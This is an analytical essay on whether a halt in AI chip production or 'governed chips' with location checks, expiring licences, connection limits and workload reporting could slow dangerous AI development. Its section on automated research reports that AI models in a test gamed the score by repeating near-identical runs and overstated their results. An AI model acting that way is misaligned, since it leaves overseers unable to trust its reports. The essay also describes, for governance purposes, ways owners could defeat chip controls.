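An AI company could run hundreds of thousands of copies of a model to do its research. Many people who fear a loss of control worry especially about this use, because the copies might quickly develop much more capable successors. Epoch AI estimates that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers has recently doubled roughly every month, so companies are already moving in this direction. Experts still disagree about how far AI can automate research.

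AI 2027 gives the most detailed estimate of the compute involved. In its scenario, a leading company in early 2027 runs 300,000 copies of its AI on the equivalent of 400,000 H100 chips, and each copy thinks about 20 times as fast as a human. By the end of the year, the company runs 600,000 faster copies on the equivalent of 1 million H100s.

The scenario assumes that the company has special inference chips, which can move data about twice as fast as H100s with the same total arithmetic speed. Data movement usually limits how fast a model can generate text. On ordinary H100s, the same work would take about 800,000 chips in early 2027 and 2 million at the end of the year, or 4% and 10% of the end-2025 stock. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had roughly 1.6 to 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, so either could have run the early-2027 number of copies by diverting about half its compute from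 other work.

The estimate depends heavily on the model's size. AI 2027 assumes 10 trillion active weights at first, about 200 times as many as V4-Pro uses. For a small model such as V4-Flash, 4,700 servers like the one with four AMD chips could handle 300,000 sessions at once, at about a tenth of the speed or less. V4-Flash is not capable enough to replace AI researchers, but a future model of its size might be.

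Running the copies also takes a small part of the compute used for the whole research programme. In AI 2027's scenario, it uses 6% of the company's compute in the last quarter of 2027. Experiments use 35%, generating training data uses 22% and training runs use 20%, with most of the rest going to customers. The company uses 15 million H100e altogether, which would be three-quarters of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025, or 30% of the 50 million H100e that may exist at the end of 2026.

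A halt could make a programme that needs 15 million H100e much harder to carry out. No company has that many today, and without new chips a company would have to buy or rent the rest from its competitors and from the many businesses that use AI for other purposes. Under a governed-chip rule, the company could still expand, but most of the chips it added might carry controls. Neither measure would stop a smaller programme that runs on chips the leading developers already use.

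### Could the most dangerous systems need chips that do not exist yet?

Some supporters of a production halt believe the world doesn't yet have enough hardware to build the most dangerous systems. The Chip Production Moratorium that Barnett, Scher and Abecassis proposed in 2025 depends on this possibility. AI 2027 offers some support for it, since its scenario does not reach artificial superintelligence until the last quarter of 2027, when the world has 100 million H100e, five times the stock at the end of 2025. But the scenario's superhuman coders, which already speed up AI research, arrive in early 2027, when the world has about half as much compute.

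Barnett's more recent work is also compatible with this view. He would let people keep running existing models under an international agreement because he does not consider them "catastrophically dangerous". He uses the term broadly, to cover models that could directly cause catastrophic harm, models that could substantially help to develop such a model, and models that someone could modify to do either. If he is right, nobody had yet made the kind of model he most wants to prevent.

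Someone may still have enough chips to make one. If one developer gathered 10 million of the 50 million H100e that may exist at the end of 2026, it could perform almost 8 × 10^28 FLOP in 90 days at half of peak speed, about 150 times the estimate for Grok 4. At the historical growth rate of fivefold a year, the largest training runs would reach this size in the second half of 2028. A halt at the end of 2026 would therefore leave room for training runs to grow for well over a year, provided that one developer could obtain a fifth of the world's chips.

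The limit would be tighter if a developer had to train each model in one place. The 700,000 H100e at New Carlisle could perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, which is no more than the trend suggests for the largest run of late 2026. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a much larger run would tie up most companies' chips for months and force them to connect several data centers, which is less efficient. Even under a halt, owners could loosen this limit by moving existing chips to a larger site, if it had enough electricity, or by letting a run continue for six months instead of three.

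The same article gives a reason to doubt that dangerous systems require enormous training runs. Companies have found that extra post-training can produce gains comparable to those from larger pre-training runs while using a tiny fraction of the compute. If this continues, a developer might reach a dangerous capability by improving a model it already has.

The hopeful case for a halt therefore depends on three conditions. The dangerous system must require more compute, for training and experiments together, than any one developer could gather from the existing stock of chips. Developers must not be able to turn an existing model into that system by post-training it or running it for longer. And better methods must not reduce the compute required too quickly. Nobody knows whether these conditions hold, because nobody knows how much compute the system would take. They are more plausible for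 an AI that far surpasses human experts than for one that can automate part of a research team's work. They do not hold for cyberattacks with open-weight models, which people can already carry out on a few chips.

The table compares the chips each activity needs with the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. The training estimates assume a 90-day run at half of peak speed, except that the upper figure for V4-Pro allows for lower efficiency.

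| Activity | Compute needed | Share of stock | Would supply measures reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack with an open-weight model | 4 to 24 chips | About 0.0001% or less | No |
| Advice on biological weapons from an open-weight model | 4 to 24 chips | About 0.0001% or less | No |
| Post-training on the scale of DeepSeek R1 | About 200 chips for a month | 0.001% | No |
| Training a model like DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1,300 to 4,000 H100e | 0.007% to 0.02% | No |
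| Training a model like Grok 4 | 65,000 H100e | 0.3% | No |
| Training at the likely scale of late 2026 | 650,000 H100e | 3% | Not for the leading developers; a halt would raise costs for others |
| Running 300,000 to 600,000 AI researchers | 800,000 to 2 million H100s | 4% to 10% | Partly; a halt would limit how many companies could do it |
| A whole automated research programme, as in AI 2027 | 15 million H100e | 75% | Yes, unless one company gathered a large share of existing chips |

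## How much would a production halt slow AI progress?

A production halt probably wouldn't slow the leading AI developers much at first, because they could take over chips that other companies use now. After a year or two, they would have to rely on methods that get more out of the same chips. For the most demanding AI systems, the eventual delay could range from none to decades, depending on how fast those methods improve and whether AI can do the research.

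### The case for a halt

In the Chip Production Moratorium, Barnett and colleagues hope that a halt could delay dangerous AI by decades. They doubt that enough hardware exists yet to build it, and they argue that near-term progress probably depends on further growth in compute. If so, stopping that growth would stop much of the progress. They think restrictions on algorithmic research would help but may not be necessary. They also suggest that one country might be able to impose a halt alone as a last resort, and that this possibility could encourage rivals to agree to one.

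The expectation of tenfold growth in two years comes from AI 2027, which forecast a slightly slower rise, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. It forecast 18 million at the end of 2025 and 40 million at the end of 2026. The world reached about 20 million in 2025 and is heading for about 50 million in 2026, so growth has kept up with the forecast. A hundredfold increase by 2030 would mean roughly a billion H100e, and a halt at 50 million would prevent most of that increase.

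Such fast growth makes the plan very sensitive to timing, as Barnett and colleagues acknowledge. When they proposed it in July 2025, the industry had sold about 12 million H100e. A halt at the end of 2026 would leave developers with four times as many.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer a model that could support a delay of decades. They try to explain the growth in AI's "time horizon", the length of the software tasks that AI agents complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the developer's methods, A. Efficiency improves according to the equation

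dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. A higher λ means that extra experiments help more, and a higher β means that new ideas get harder to find as methods improve. If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. Progress is then proportional to the growth of compute, so if compute grew half as fast, the time horizon would too.

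Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this with the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. Models in each family share the same methods but differ in training compute, and their time horizons rose with compute roughly as predicted. The researchers then applied their forecasting model to OpenAI's spending plans, which imply slower growth in compute from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the past trend suggests.

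A halt would eventually reduce the growth of compute to zero. Suppose that efficiency is tripling every year when this happens, and that λ and β both equal 1, which fits a past in which efficiency and compute each grew about threefold a year. Efficiency then stops growing exponentially and follows a straight line:

A(t) = A(0) × (1 + 1.1t)

After ten years without additional compute, methods would be 12 times as efficient. Before the halt, a developer that quadrupled its compute and tripled its efficiency in one year would have made the same gain. On these assumptions, a delay of decades is realistic. But in the model, experiments are the only limit on research, which rules out any contribution from AI researchers. The calculation also begins only when a developer can no longer get more chips.

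### How far leading developers could grow without new chips

OpenAI used about 1.7 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents (H100e) sold by the end of 2025. In principle, its compute could have grown almost twelvefold without any new chips. It had been quadrupling every year, and at that pace OpenAI would have needed 21 months to take over the whole stock.

The room for growth is shrinking. Forecasts of data center capacity cited by Epoch AI suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have about 7 million H100e at the end of 2026. Either company, but not both, could then grow sevenfold within a stock of 50 million, which would take 17 months at the same pace. If both kept quadrupling each year, they would use up the stock in 11 months, even if they got everyone else's chips.

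AI companies can keep growing by taking a larger share of the world's compute for much longer if factories keep running. In an example from Epoch AI, two companies together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own compute every year while the world total triples. They hold about 80% after five years. If a halt kept the world total fixed, the same growth would bring them to 80% after one year.

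In practice, the leading developers would struggle to get nearly that much compute. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute and are developing competing models. Google rents chips to Anthropic, but it might keep more for itself if it could no longer buy replacements. Other owners have long contracts with customers or profitable uses of their own for the chips.

Cost would also limit the transfer. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Seven times as much compute would cost $350 billion a year at the same prices, and scarcity would push prices up. Anthropic's revenue was growing very fast and had reached an annual rate of nearly $45 billion in May 2026. Investors might still cover the difference if they believed that whoever held the chips would dominate the industry.

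A developer could also move chips from serving customers to research. OpenAI split its compute evenly between the two in 2025, so moving everything to research would double its research compute, equivalent to six months of growth at its recent pace. But the company would lose the revenue that helps pay for the chips. AI 2027 projects a smaller shift, with about 20% of the leading company's compute still serving customers in late 2027. Starting from an even split, that would increase research compute by 60%, equivalent to about four months of growth.

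Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop suddenly when leading developers can't expand any further. It notes that steady spending would keep adding chips for years, that chips would keep improving, and that companies can develop new models with a fixed amount of compute. A production halt would remove the first two sources of progress. Smaller developers and universities would run short of chips long before OpenAI, which would outbid them.

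### Getting more from the same chips

The training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026 because of better algorithms, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). That is about 2.5-fold a year.

For more capable models, Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the compute needed for training by anywhere from 3x to 60x a year. Suppose that training a dangerous system with the methods of late 2026 would take a thousand times as much compute as 10 million H100e could supply in 90 days. Those chips could train the system in 90 days after a little over six years of progress at 3x a year, three years at 10x, or about 20 months at 60x.

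The rate is uncertain partly because nobody can observe it directly. Researchers estimate how much models have improved, subtract the part explained by additional compute, and attribute the rest to better methods. Developers have published little about their training compute since 2024, which makes the subtraction unreliable. The estimates also measure different parts of development. Cunningham and colleagues list one of 3x a year for pre-training alone, and others of 3.5x and 10x for the whole process.

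A single innovation can also distort the rate. By one estimate, the switch to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. It also made each answer more expensive. A developer can make such a switch only once, so a high rate in one year may not continue into the next.

Some of the progress that researchers attribute to better methods comes from better training data. Developers can pay experts to write examples or design exercises for models, and they could keep doing so if chip production halted.

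### Do better methods depend on growing compute?

If methods improve mainly because developers have more compute to try them on, a halt would slow improvements in methods as well as growth in compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that better methods cut the compute needed for pre-training by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out where this gain came from in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

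Researchers took a small modern language model, undid one innovation at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most innovations cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all the tested ones together cut it by about 8x. Published estimates for untested innovations brought the total to about 76x, which left most of the 22,000x gain unexplained.

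Comparing designs at different scales revealed most of the missing gain. Since 2017, developers have built language models with a design called the transformer, which replaced an older one called the LSTM. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy accuracy target, and only a twenty-ninth to reach a harder target that took more compute. Extrapolating that trend to the training runs of 2023 gives the transformer a 352x advantage. At that scale, a better balance between model size and the amount of training data contributed another 3.7x, and smaller improvements contributed 2.6x. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,400x.

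The transformer became more valuable as developers gave it more compute. Judging by these figures, a developer that adopted it in 2017 and never got more compute would have gained less than tenfold from the other innovations by 2023, leaving aside better data. That is about 1.5x a year, a rate at which a thousandfold reduction would take 17 years. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. Under such limits, developers could also miss good ideas, because a method that works best at large scale may look unimpressive in a small test.

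The figure of 352x rests on a very long extrapolation, because the largest model tested had 29 million weights. Ho and colleagues had earlier looked for effects of scale in data on published models and judged them negligible, although the later experiments tested the question more directly. Gundlach and colleagues also covered innovations only up to 2023, which leaves out reasoning models and the recent gains from post-training.

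After a production halt, developers would keep the huge clusters they already had, so they could still run large experiments and use any new method that worked at that size. The halt would rule out only methods that required larger clusters.

Researchers might also look for different kinds of methods. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found methods suited to large scale because they expected more compute every year. In a lasting shortage, they would have good reason to look for methods that need less, as university researchers already do. DeepSeek's V4-Pro shows how far a developer can get with such methods, but under a halt the leading companies would have nobody ahead of them to copy.

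### Could AI researchers make up for missing chips?

AI systems that do research could find better methods, which would produce better AI researchers, and so on. A production halt could not prevent a software-only intelligence explosion, in which this loop keeps gaining speed without additional hardware.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much more productive AI would have to make research for methods to keep improving at the same rate with no more chips or staff. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Making methods 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to a model's score. To sustain the rate of improvement, those 6.5 points would also have to make research 2.7 times as productive, or about 15% more productive for each point. Above 15%, progress would accelerate.

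The benefit so far seems smaller. Anthropic's staff estimated in early 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company's best model in early 2025, so a fourfold increase over that period works out to about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated the effect, but that each additional point is becoming more valuable.

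Even very capable AI researchers might have to wait for experiments to finish. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily AI developers can substitute research labour for compute. In its main model the two are good substitutes, so a large supply of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. In a second version, which accounts for the growing size of experiments near the frontier, labour can hardly replace compute at all. The data are too limited to show which version is right.

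AI agents that do research also need chips to run on. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how much such agents speed up the company's work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some OpenAI researchers run up agent bills of as much as $23,000 a day. At $2 per chip-hour, that would rent about 480 H100s for the day. Under a halt, the company would have to take the chips for its agents from experiments, training or customers.

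Better methods would ease the shortage somewhat, because the same chips could run more AI researchers and more experiments of a given size. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how more efficient AI increases the research each chip can do. But it leaves out possible compute shortages in training or experiments, so it can't show whether a halt would stop the loop.

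Recent tests suggest that AI is much better at the engineering side of research than at finding new ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a post-training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The models had never seen the human method, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments, about what four chips provide in a month.

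GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training, apparently by copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did not fully match the human method even though it was probably in their training data.

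In a separate test, described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the agents gave up their most ambitious goals within a day and responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of trying another approach.

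AI does better when the goal is clear and easy to measure. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a trial in which people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Udinmwen reports that agents at OpenAI complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but fail at three-quarters of complex coding tasks related to inference. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue, according to AISI's *Technical primer*.

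These abilities are improving quickly, and they could improve further after a halt while the leading developers were still adding chips. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated a 60% chance that AI could build its own successor by the end of 2028. If Clark is right, the shortage might begin only shortly before developers had a way around it.

### How long the delay might be

The table below gives rough delays for a system that, with late-2026 methods, would need a thousand times the compute a leading developer has then. The developer starts with 7 million H100e. Without a halt, its compute quadruples every year. With a halt, its compute grows at the same pace until the developer controls all 50 million H100e, and then stops growing. Methods improve threefold a year until that point, except in the last two rows, where they improve at the stated rate throughout.

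| Improvement in methods once compute stops growing | Delay caused by the halt |
|---|---|
| Slows to a straight line, with no help from AI researchers | 25 years |
| Slows to 1.5x a year | 7 years |
| Slows, but AI adds 9% to research productivity per index point | 6 years |
| Continues at 3x a year | 21 months |
| Continues at 10x a year | 3 months |
| Continues at 60x a year | None |

The evidence fits the middle rows best, which suggests a delay of roughly two to seven years. A delay of decades would require AI researchers to contribute almost nothing, but they already contribute something. At the other extreme, 60x a year is the highest published estimate, and methods would probably improve more slowly once compute stopped growing.

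A developer could not obtain every chip in the world. If it could get only half of them, the delay at 3x a year would rise from 21 months to 28. On the other hand, Epoch AI doubts that the leading developers can keep quadrupling their compute for many more years, even without a halt. If their compute would have grown more slowly anyway, a halt would delay them less.

The delay also depends on how much compute the system needs. If it needed only ten times the developer's compute, a halt would cause no delay. The developer would reach that level in 11 months with or without new chips, by taking over other companies' chips and improving its methods.

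### Would progress jump when the halt ended?

A pause can create an overhang, which is unused potential that builds up during the pause and allows a sudden jump when it ends. A ban on large training runs would create one if factories kept making chips. If the world's stock of compute grew 2.5-fold a year, it would be about six times as large after a two-year ban. Developers could start much larger training runs as soon as the ban ended, using any better methods they had found during it. The new systems might then arrive faster than governments or safety researchers could prepare for them.

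A production halt would avoid most of this problem because no unused chips would pile up. After the halt ended, the stock of chips could grow only as fast as factories made new ones. Doubling a stock of 50 million H100e would take 15 months at 10 million a quarter, the rate expected for late 2026. Governments could watch the effects during that time and could stop production again.

Ideas could still accumulate during a halt and speed up progress once it ends. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better methods help only developers with enough compute to use them. In their formula, capability equals compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and the quality of methods. If both start at 10, capability is 100. Raising the quality of methods to 40 while a halt keeps compute at 10 changes nothing. But when production resumes and compute doubles to 20, capability rises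 to 400, compared with 200 if methods had not improved. The more algorithmic progress depends on scale, the more a halt slows AI while it lasts, and the faster progress could be afterwards.

Chip designs could also improve during a halt. AI 2027 estimates that chip efficiency has improved by about 1.35x a year. If that continued through a five-year halt, the first new chips would be about 4.5 times as efficient as the last ones made before it. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because engineers learn a lot from manufacturing chips.

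The largest build-up of chips could come before a halt begins. Barnett warns that governments might stockpile chips if they expected a future ban on advanced AI development, and companies would have the same incentive. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year and a halt announced at the end of 2026 took effect a year later, factories would add about 70 million H100e in the meantime, more than doubling the existing stock.

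## What can governed chips do, and are they ready?

A governed-chip rule would let factories keep making chips, so its value depends on what the built-in controls can prevent. Companies can already check roughly where a chip is. Controls that would stop a chip or limit what it can be used for exist mainly as designs, and nobody has shown that they would withstand a determined government.

Similar controls are common in consumer electronics. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, gives the example of the iPhone, which has a security circuit that keeps unapproved software from running. AI chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel already have many of the features that governed chips would need. Some firms can remotely switch off certain functions of a chip they have sold, or check that nobody has altered its software. But the makers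 rarely designed these features to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip, and CNAS considers them too weak to do so without much more work.

### Finding out where a chip is

The United States restricts exports of the best AI chips to China, but it has no reliable way to track a chip after the first sale. CNAS describes a smuggler who set up a company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips to China in 2024 and 2025. If each was about as fast as an H100, they would make up only about 2% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, but they would be enough to train six models on the scale of Grok 4 at once.

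The leading proposal for tracking chips uses the time that signals take to travel. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The server checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from the right chip, and measures how long the exchange took. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways. So:

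maximum distance = round-trip time in milliseconds × 150 km

If a server in Singapore receives a valid reply from a chip after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 km away. The island of Hainan in southern China is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, and the Chinese mainland is farther, so the chip cannot be in either. Any reply within 13 milliseconds would rule out both.

The same reply is much weaker evidence of where the chip actually is. A circle with a radius of 600 km around Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur and much of Sumatra. The chip is probably closer than the limit, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and cables seldom run straight. Each millisecond the chip spends on the signature also adds 150 km to the limit. Servers in several cities can narrow the area, since the chip must be inside all of their circles. Even so, the best accuracy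 is about 20 miles, a figure that Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) attributes to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). That is enough to distinguish Singapore from China, but not two data centers in the same city.

A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer than it is, because the reply cannot travel faster than light. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, therefore describes timing replies as hard to fool. GPS is far more precise but easier to fake. A slow reply proves little, however. A chip that replies after 30 milliseconds could be up to 4,500 km from Singapore, a range that includes most of China, or it could be in Singapore on a congested network. Someone would have to repeat the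 test or visit the site to find out.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, compares signal timing with alternatives including physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and GPS. CSET's researchers asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only signal timing and physical inspections met all four tests. Tavenner reports that they also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and that physical inspections did not find more smuggled chips per dollar than signal timing in any of them. The researchers would still use inspectors to follow up on suspicious results.

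Repeated location checks would have helped in the Malaysian case. The chips were in the right place when the inspectors came, but they would have failed a later check or stopped replying once the chips were moved. CSET expects location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. It also warns that policymakers have given too little attention to the method's "significant shortcomings." Nobody can know in advance how much smuggling the checks would deter.

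A location check also doesn't disable a smuggled chip. A chip that stops replying may have been stolen, but it may also have broken down or lost its connection. Nor does the check show who is using a chip in a permitted country. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might serve an American company's customers or belong to a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. Chips in Malaysia that a Chinese developer rents over the internet would pass every location check.

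### Licences that run out

Designers propose a licence requirement, under which a chip stops unless it keeps receiving permission to continue. This would let the authorities stop a chip they could not find. They could not rely on sending it a signal to switch off, because a new owner might have disconnected it from the internet.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes how this could work:

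1. When the chip starts, its usage allowance is zero.
2. The chip generates a random number, and its owner sends the number to the authority that issues licences.
3. If the authority approves, it signs the number with a secret key and returns it as a licence.
4. The chip checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When none is left, the chip stops.

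The random number changes with each request, so an old licence cannot be reused. The chip needs only a public key, which can check signatures but not create them, so an attacker who read the key from the circuits could not use it to forge a licence.

A company could put the licence check in firmware, the basic software that controls a chip. Petrie earlier proposed this as the fastest option, because it would use security hardware that chips already have, and it might work for some chips already in use. But a skilled attacker would have to defeat the check in only one place.

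The newer design puts thousands of separate "security blocks" into the circuitry. Each block checks its own licences and controls a small but necessary function, such as an addition or a junction where data can go one of two ways. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in a chip like the H100.

An attacker would have to disable a great many blocks without damaging the functions they control. If the attacker had a 99% chance of success with each block, the chance of disabling 1,000 of them without a failure would be about one in 23,000. This assumes that the blocks fail independently, but a design mistake common to all of them could let an attacker defeat them together. Petrie therefore recommends putting several different designs on each chip, including some that would remain secure if a quantum computer broke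 the usual codes.

Licences have to be short to be useful. If they lasted a week, the authorities would have about a dozen chances to stop a 90-day training run. If they lasted 90 days, the developer could finish before the first renewal. Either way, the authorities would need a reason to refuse renewal, and the licence system does not show them what a chip is computing, so an owner in good standing could train or run almost anything.

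Petrie's design is meant to prevent unauthorised use of at least 10,000 chips. That would stop a smuggler from building a large training cluster. It might not stop someone who spent a lot of money to unlock two dozen chips, enough to run Kimi K3.

### Limits on connections between chips

Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data quickly. In the simplest arrangement, each group of chips works on different examples, and after every step the groups combine their corrections to the model's weights. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per correction, each group sends about 2,000 gigabytes per step. That takes 16 seconds over a connection of 1,000 gigabits per second and almost four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. At 10,000 steps, the exchanges would take two days over the faster connection and five years over the slower one.

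A governed chip could allow fast connections only within a group of limited size. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests encrypting the traffic between chips. Chips could then exchange data only with approved partners, and an inspector could confirm which chips were working together. Owners might welcome the encryption because it would also make their models harder to steal.

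The right limit is difficult to choose. A limit of 256 chips would rule out the largest training runs, but it would still allow running any open-weight model mentioned so far and repeating DeepSeek R1's reinforcement learning, which took about 200 chips. It would also allow some pre-training. 256 B300s have the computing power of 640 H100s and, at half of peak speed, could match the roughly 10^25 FLOP of DeepSeek V4-Pro's pre-training in six months.

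The limit would also weaken with time, because each new generation of chips does more work. CNAS suggests a limit that the exporter can change after the sale, so that changing the policy does not require new hardware. Developers could respond by letting each group of chips train longer between exchanges or by compressing the data they send. These methods make training less efficient, but a developer with plenty of chips and no legal alternative might accept that.

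### Reporting what a chip computes

Workload reporting differs from the controls described so far, which do not require anyone to know what a chip is doing. The chip would keep a signed record of its work that the owner could not alter. O'Gara and colleagues think such records could show how much compute a developer used, what data and training methods it used, and whether it had deployed a model. The records would not have to reveal the model or the data themselves.

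An auditor could then check a developer's account of how it used its chips. Ten thousand H100s running for 90 days at half of peak speed perform about 8 × 10^25 operations. If the developer could attribute only 5 × 10^25 of these to work for customers, the other 3 × 10^25 would be enough to exceed a 10^25 FLOP limit on training. The check would fail if the developer had other chips that the auditor did not know about, and nearly everyone who bought chips before a governed-chip rule would have some.

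*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) includes this kind of monitoring in a treaty proposed by MIRI. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored facility. At half of peak speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so an unmonitored group could do only small training runs in a reasonable time.

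Monitoring under the treaty would start by distinguishing training from inference. But the two overlap in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from huge numbers of answers that it generates through inference. A developer could generate the answers on chips approved for inference and train the model on them elsewhere.

Even a perfect test would not stop harmful inference. A model that looks for flaws in software performs the same kind of computation whether its user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. Someone would have to read the user's requests to tell the difference, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that badly designed controls could become a tool for surveillance or expose trade secrets. The server with four AMD chips that ran DeepSeek V4-Flash counts as less than one H100e, so the treaty's limit of 16 H100e would also allow it.

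### A chip whose rules can change

Governments don't know which rules they will want in five years, and they cannot easily change a chip's circuits after it is made. Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG), a design by Petrie and colleagues, is meant to solve this problem by pairing each AI chip with a secure processor, inside an enclosure that detects attempts to open it. The secure processor would check each job against the current rules and let the AI chip run only if the job complied. Governments could change the rules through signed updates, and could choose to make those updates require approval from several countries.

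One FlexHEG chip could combine the controls described above by requiring a licence, limiting connections, and stopping a training run at a set number of operations. But it could enforce only rules that someone had turned into a precise test, such as a limit of 10^25 operations, which a processor can count. No known test reliably shows whether a conversation will help someone make a biological weapon.

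A rule based on approved models would be easier to check. Petrie suggests licences that let a chip compute only with particular model weights. Al Ramiah and colleagues include a similar idea, "model locking", among the hardware controls in their Compute Pause Button. If governed chips ran only approved models, people could not use them to run a dangerous open-weight model or a copy with its safeguards removed. This is the only control discussed here that might prevent small-scale misuse by a lawful owner. It would also be the most intrusive, because every researcher or business that modified a model would need approval for the new version.

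### Which dangers the controls could reach

The table shows what each control might do about four dangers on governed chips.

| Danger | Location checks | Licences | Connection limits | Workload reports and rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | Provide leads | Stop the chips when the last licence runs out | Limit the size of a smuggled cluster | Little effect if the new owner stops reporting |
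| Misuse of an open-weight model by a lawful owner | No effect | Help only if the authorities already suspect the owner | No effect, because a few chips are enough | Help only if chips can run nothing but approved models |
| Secret training of a frontier model | No effect if the chips stay in place | Can stop it after someone discovers it | Can prevent the largest runs | Can reveal it if reports cover all the developer's chips |
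| Many copies of a model doing AI research | No effect | Can stop it if the authorities decide to | Little effect | Can show the amount of inference but perhaps not its purpose |

The last danger is harder to control than large training runs, although it may need even more chips. The copies can work in thousands of small groups with little traffic between them, so a limit on connections hardly affects them. In a workload report, they might look like the coding agents that the same company rents to its customers. A government could still cap each company's inference, but that would restrict ordinary business too.

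Licences have the widest reach, but only when the authorities know whom to refuse. Combining controls would help. For example, a chip that failed a location check could lose its licence automatically, so the failed check would stop the chip as well as give investigators a lead. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that companies could then sell to more countries, because they could deactivate chips that ended up in the wrong place.

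### Tampering, stolen keys and the danger of a switch

The owner of a governed chip physically possesses it, often for years, and may have a strong reason to defeat its controls. Petrie designed the off-switch mainly to withstand a secret private project with about a billion dollars and expert engineers. Petrie's more ambitious goal is to protect it against a government, which might have people inside the company that designs or makes the chips and might know of weaknesses in the codes that protect them.

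Location checks depend on a secret key inside each chip. If someone copied the key from a smuggled chip, an ordinary computer in Singapore could answer the check in the chip's place. The simplest software versions of the check are probably the easiest to cheat this way. Each chip has its own key, though, so a smuggler with 10,000 chips would need to extract 10,000 keys or find a flaw that all the chips shared.

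The most valuable key in a licensing system belongs to the authority that issues the licences. A thief with that key could approve any number of chips, and someone who destroyed every copy could permanently disable all the chips that depended on it. Extra copies protect against loss but give thieves more places to look. Petrie recommends requiring several organisations to sign together, which helps with both problems. If any three of five organisations could jointly issue a licence, a thief would have to steal three keys, and two could be lost without stopping any chips. Using separate keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage further.

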